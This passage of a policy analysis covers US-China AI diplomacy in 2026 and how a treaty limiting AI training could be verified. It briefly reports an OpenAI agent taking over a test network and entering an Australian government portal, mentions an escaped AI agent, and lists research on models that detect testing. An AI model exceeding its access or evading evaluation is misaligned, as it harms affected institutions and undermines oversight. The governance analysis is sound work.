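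Both governments endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that it is not binding and that 88 countries and organisations backed it, a number that later reached 91. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Kratsios telling the summit that same week, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He could say this and still sign because the declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, it also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which suits two governments that do not want outsiders supervising their developers.

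China's endorsement did not reflect much involvement either. The summit coincided with Chinese New Year, and one participant saw hardly any Chinese presence, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). So the summits regained both signatures by moving away from the subject the two countries disagreed on.

### The United Nations

The two governments cooperated best at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on helping poorer countries develop their AI capacity. Both passed by consensus. Neither is binding, so each country could support the other's priority without taking on legal obligations.

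In that year's Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, governments also promised to create two new bodies. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, without giving either the power to make rules. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss cooperation and share good practice with companies, researchers and campaigners.

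In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. A Trump administration diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two American and two Chinese scientists serve on the panel.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, although *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the session as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

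The session's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and another session was scheduled for May 2027 in New York. The summary lists areas where views were converging, such as closing the gap between rich and poor countries and protecting children. The disagreement between the United States and China was not about these aims.

Governments and other groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This helps explain why Beijing likes to call the United Nations the main channel. Many governments there want computing power and training more than limits on frontier models, and China has been offering such help since 2024. Moving the dispute to the United Nations would partly shift its subject from safety to capacity-building.

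The scientific panel's first report did address safety. The panel found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. They were probably wise, but Beijing can now cite the computing figures as proof of American dominance, and Washington can cite them as proof that chip controls work.

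The panel has a three-year term, whereas the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

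SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 countries to join WAICO. It places 16 in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union. Ten of the original 29 countries were African, so it was unfair of some specialists gathered by Tanner and colleagues in July to say that few African countries had joined.

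WAICO's treaty confines it to civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. It is meant to match countries that need AI tools with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source projects, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. These functions would not let it inspect a laboratory or order a company to withdraw a model. Its work on standards could still matter commercially, because Chinese products would have an advantage in any country that adopted Chinese-led standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will produce real variety in standards or simply spread Chinese-led ones.

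A Council of all the members makes decisions. Two-thirds of them must attend, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could be enough, or fewer if some abstained. China therefore has no formal veto and would have to get its way by other means, such as hosting the headquarters, paying for projects and supplying much of the technology. The treaty also allows companies and individuals to contribute money if the Council approves.

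The treaty takes effect once three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that an organisation of three could then take decisions with one vote in favour. This is slightly wrong, because the quorum would be two members and decisions need a two-thirds majority, so both would have to agree unless one abstained. But the broader worry is sound, since the organisation could still speak in the world's name when hardly any countries had ratified the treaty.

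China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO treaty on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to do so. Three days later, Yicai reported, the foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running. Russia has also accepted the treaty. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the treaty took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, and the date probably applies only to the decree. No third ratification is publicly known, so WAICO may not yet have legally existed in early December.

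At the July gathering, speakers said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had done more for poorer countries' AI capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. WAICO has not narrowed the dispute with Washington and was hardly designed to, since none of its three stated priorities concerns frontier models.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories. After the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, several signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that some countries would rather deal with both powers than choose one.

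### The testing institutes

The most technical of the official bodies is the network of government institutes that test AI models. It grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, chaired by the United States. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They wanted to develop common testing methods so that institutes would interpret each other's results the same way. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute had already done.

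China was not a founding member and does not appear to have joined since. In February 2025, Chinese research organisations presented their own association as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that rates Chinese models, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and equipment.

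There are good reasons for keeping China out, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains knowledge about building weapons. But China's absence weakens the results. When American and British testers examined Kimi K3 that same month, no Chinese partner institute had agreed to the method beforehand, so a Chinese official could easily dismiss the findings as foreign propaganda. Tests of ordinary reliability would be a safer place to start working together.

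### What the scientists agreed

Scientists have found it easier to agree, partly because they choose whom to invite. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the researchers agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers.

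OpenAI has probably crossed the red line on cyberattacks, which some of the world's best-known computer scientists drew less than three years earlier and no government had made binding. The scientists wanted no AI system even to be capable of such an attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now taken over a hardened but undefended test network.

The *International AI Safety Report* has closer ties to governments because the countries at the Bletchley summit asked for it. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had supported the previous one, declined to.

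The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes into the most technical detail. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it, after a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list the research that they consider most urgent, including:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- clear red lines for abilities that would let a model undermine human control;
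- trials in which testers deliberately retrain an open-weight model to do harm, before its developer releases it;
- methods for checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems;
- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese organisations. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They also include officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, so China's testers do meet some of the network's members. None of the listed affiliations is a US government body.

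Bengio and colleagues argue that companies and countries can share this kind of research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, which is true of much of it. But the contributors agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid, and they describe the result as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

Many of the same experts also take part in several of these forums. Bengio helped to convene the International Dialogues, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the Singapore committee and co-chairs the UN panel. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, belong to both the Dialogues and the Singapore committee. Specialists at the July gathering saw views on AI risk converging across these forums, but this was partly because the forums share members.

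### Did any of it reach an official text?

The best example of an international expert assessment influencing American law is California's SB 53, though it is a state law and the influence was indirect. The law, which covers frontier models, requires developers to report four categories of incident. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July discussion, these provisions draw partly on the *International AI Safety Report*. California adopted the law in September 2025, before the 2026 edition came out, so the influence must have come from an earlier edition.

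Participants in the same discussion made a similar claim about China, saying that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. The participants are anonymous, and the summary does not identify the law. China has no general AI law, so they may have meant one of its narrower rules or standards.

Chinese official documents contain parallels that suggest influence but don't establish it. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, the standards committee TC260 warned of AI that might copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 the Singapore contributors recommended that each AI agent have a traceable identity, as few permissions as possible and a human overseer. TC260 gave nearly the same advice in September. But the fear of self-copying machines is decades old, and limiting permissions is ordinary practice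 in computer security. The contributors also consulted Chinese rules as they wrote, so those rules may have influenced the recommendations instead. A citation in one of TC260's documents, or an account by someone who helped draft them, would be much better evidence.

| Body | US position | Chinese position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared warning of catastrophic harm; no duties |
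| Seoul summit, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Voluntary company promises, including one Chinese company's |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed | Disagreement in public |
| Delhi summit, 2026 | Endorsed, while rejecting global governance | Endorsed | Agreement mainly on spreading AI's benefits |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Led one, co-sponsored the other | The same | Consensus on general aims |
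| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel; sent an adviser to the Dialogue | Wants the UN to be the main channel | One report without recommendations, one summary |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder, host and first to ratify | 38 signatories; still setting up |
| Network of testing institutes | Founding member | Outside | Common methods without China |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Supported the previous edition, declined to back the 2026 one | Backed the 2026 edition | Shared evidence; an earlier edition had some influence on Californian law |
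| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Companies and academics; no government body listed | Companies, academics and a state institute | Agreed research priorities |

### Should two countries write the rules?

This record seems to favour a bilateral approach. By the UN panel's figures, a training limit accepted by both the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The specialists at the July gathering doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. Two governments can also discuss an escaped AI agent in confidence, which is not possible among the General Assembly's 193 members.

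China replies that technology which affects everyone should not belong to a few. The Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complained in November that developing countries were badly under-represented in AI governance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, similarly said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

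China has an interest in this argument because it can expect more support in a large assembly than in talks with Bessent. It does not always follow the principle itself. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. China's foreign ministry has also called the two-country AI Dialogue "an important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, Global Times reported.

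The argument for involving other countries is still a good one, regardless of who makes it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, but Australia is not part of the incident channel. Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies rent, so any limit on computing power would need Malaysia's help. Two governments alone also cannot supervise how people around the world use open-weight models.

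Nuclear accidents offer a precedent for combining the two approaches. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, countries adopted a convention on early warning, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The convention needed the superpowers' consent, but it also needed a place to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had its own technical staff, already provided one, whereas AI has no such agency. Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing on a form for reporting AI incidents and then let other countries use it, so that Australia would be warned even if it took no part in the talks.

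## Could a stronger agreement be checked?

With the methods available in 2026, the United States and China could probably check a limit on the largest AI training runs, because those runs need data centres that are hard to hide. They could not reliably check the much lower limit in the most detailed draft treaty, or a ban on AI research. Methods that would show what a chip is computing are years from being ready.

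### A treaty on paper

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe, drafted a complete treaty. They admit that the political will for it does not exist.

The main limit is on the computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs). Countries would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that much to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

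The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a registered and monitored facility. Owners could still run existing models. Countries would also ban research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which China has long wanted. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both the United States and China.

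The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so if China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the search. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected country has no right to refuse a surprise inspection, although no member has ever demanded one.

### Six ways to check

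*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) separates three tasks that no single method covers: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are genuine.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | New chips on their way from factory to data centre | Older chips with no known owner; smuggled chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | Location checks could start in about a year |
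| Inspecting data centres | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Unknown sites; what the chips compute | Layout, security, perhaps military work | Usable now |
| Chips that report their use | Large training runs | Chips without the feature; skilled tampering | What the owner uses the chips for | No working prototype |
| Checking declared training runs | False declarations | Undeclared runs | Code, data and model design | Research stage |
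| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams; research done by AI | Personal, commercial and state secrets | Common in other fields |
| Intelligence collection | Large hidden data centres | Small or well-disguised ones | How the spies found out | In use |

**Counting chips.** Inspectors would start counting at the factories. They would have few places to watch, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. More work would probably identify the owners of most of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would stay unaccounted for.

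Inspectors would also need to know whether a registered chip had moved. A server can send the chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among the methods that could be working in about a year. The paper is about enforcing American chip controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same tools could help monitor an international agreement.

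Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates data centre inspections as ready to use. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but they couldn't tell from a power meter whether the chips were training AI or running, say, a climate simulation.

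**Chips that report their use.** An H100 already counts the operations it performs, but engineers built the counter for debugging, and a government that owned the chip could probably falsify the count. A design that is harder to tamper with would add a second processor in a sealed case. This processor would record everything entering and leaving the chip and erase its keys if anyone opened the case. Ansari cites one estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years to get enough of them into use.

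China might refuse such chips anyway, because a chip that reports to foreign inspectors has something close to the backdoors Chinese regulators feared in Nvidia's chips. A cruder alternative is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed far faster connections than running one, so chips joined by slow cables could run models but not train them.

**Checking declared training runs.** The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, with a record of the data it used. An inspector picks one stretch of the training, repeats it and compares the result with the developer's saved copy. The inspector needs access to the code and data to do this. Cryptographic proofs might one day make that access unnecessary, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that earlier proofs of this kind did not keep the model's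 architecture secret. The two countries could instead repeat the training on a neutral computer cluster that both trusted, if they could agree on who would build it.

**Interviews and whistleblowers** matter most for the research ban, because some research needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the new methods in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody knows how to find every cluster that small. Researchers are easier to watch, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI.

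Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offering asylum to their families. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to this, since it would have to let Chinese engineers report on their own government and move abroad. Interviews will also reveal less as AI does more of the research.

**Intelligence collection.** Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. One image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner disguised the site.

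### How many chips would break the limit?

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for AI work. Suppose that a secret project runs its chips for 90 days and gets half of that speed on average:

- 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds.
- Each chip performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 7,776,000 operations, or about 3.85 × 10²¹.
- 10²⁴ ÷ (3.85 × 10²¹) is about 260 chips.

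At 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, about 130 chips would be enough. Newer chips are faster still. The table shows how the number of chips needed changes with the limit, assuming 16-bit precision and about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to cross it in 90 days | Electricity | Could satellites find an undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty) | 260 | 0.26 megawatts | No |
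| 10²⁵ FLOP (the level at which extra duties begin in EU law) | 2,600 | 2.6 megawatts | Not reliably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | 26 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other proposals) | 260,000 | 260 megawatts | Yes |

Satellites could therefore be used to check a limit of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more on a 90-day run, but not the draft's limit, which is about 40 times lower. A million untraced chips, if all were as fast as an H100, would be enough for more than 3,800 clusters of 260 chips each.

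A higher limit would be easier to check but would permit much more capable models. The draft's limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

### Better methods need fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Historically, the amount needed has fallen to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 260 H100s for 90 days today would need 29 two years from now and ten three years from now. Someone could then train it with the 16 chips that the draft lets people keep without monitoring.

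Scher and colleagues propose the research ban for this reason. The main reply to doubts about enforcing the ban is that most researchers obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A secret team would also eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and this would make the team easier to find.

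A ban would probably slow progress a great deal without stopping it. A single invention can also undo years of limits. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation to about a seventh of what it had been. The inspectors might not learn of the next such invention until somebody had used it.

### Chips made in China

Counting chips is practical because few factories make the best ones, but China is building its own chip industry. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "generations behind" in key parts of chipmaking and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs.

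Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for any country to hide today. But the draft would require any factory that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips, so China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its known factories or halt an industry it has spent years building.

Delay makes a stronger agreement harder to check. If chips that report their own use take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, many more factories may be able to make chips without this feature by then.

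### Inspectors as spies

Developers would have to show reviewers all their code and data for every training run above 10²² FLOP. American companies already accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models, and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Chinese officials could fear that American inspectors were mapping their data centres for a later attack.

The draft would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, and would allow less intrusive checks at military sites. Scher also suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only violations, though both governments would have to trust that nobody had fooled or altered the system.

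Ansari argues that monitored chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. Even a powerful state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time, but it might slip a backdoor into a whole production run at the factory.

These measures would reduce the espionage problem but not remove it, because inspectors have to learn something to confirm compliance. The treaty itself would make some secrets less valuable, such as how to train a larger model, since nobody would be allowed to train one. But anyone planning to leave the treaty would still want that knowledge.

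### A comparison with nuclear missiles

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most of their nuclear missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections. Inspectors could stay at the gates of certain former missile factories, where they weighed vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile and X-rayed some of them. They could not go inside the factories. These rules let each country check the other for banned missiles while exposing few other secrets.

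The same arrangement would reveal much less at a data centre, because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. A missile is large, has one purpose and was banned outright, so finding a single one proved a violation. An AI chip is legal, and can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors at the gate could measure electricity, heat and network traffic, but these would only give clues about what the chips were doing. The finished model could be sent out over a cable.

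Cheating might also matter more under an AI treaty than it did under the 1987 missile treaty. A few hidden missiles would have changed little when each side had thousands of warheads. If a hidden project could build superintelligence, one undetected violation might be decisive, so an AI treaty would need much better detection. Even then, detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that a treaty survives. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it.

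### Threatening sabotage instead

A rival proposal would rely on threats rather than inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. This threat is meant to deter any country from trying. The proposal requires no signed agreement, which is attractive because the two governments can barely agree on a telephone line.

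Countries have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer virus, Stuxnet, to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Deterrence also requires each government to know when the other has gone too far. Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise, so rivals will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. One government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. They add that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quick to use force in a crisis. The threat of attack would also give each country a reason to scatter and hide its chips, which would make a later treaty harder to check.

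Supporters can reply that frontier training still needs enormous data centres, and that a cyberattack to delay a training run is much less dangerous than a war. This makes the threat of sabotage most credible against a large and obvious project. It doesn't help against 260 chips in an ordinary building, because a government would have to find them first.

Scher and colleagues also allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a country that breaks the limits. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to keep that promise after missiles have hit a data centre on its own soil.

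### From dialogue to treaty

The draft outlines a gradual route to the treaty. In the first stage, the two presidents would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, and their governments would start research on verification. In the second, the governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most powerful systems and data centres each year, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would test ways of checking how chips are used, and in the fourth, they would put the treaty into force. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then, perhaps, building superintelligence.

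By December 2026 the United States and China had opened a dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel, but had made none of the other promises. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials begin by giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and taking their questions. That would require little of the United States and might persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real.

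Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step. It would reveal no code, and satellites could at least confirm that a declared data centre existed and look for large undeclared ones. But advance notice would not be enough to enforce Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one. A company's chips would stay busy during the wait, so an inspector would have to know which model was running on them and what it was doing.
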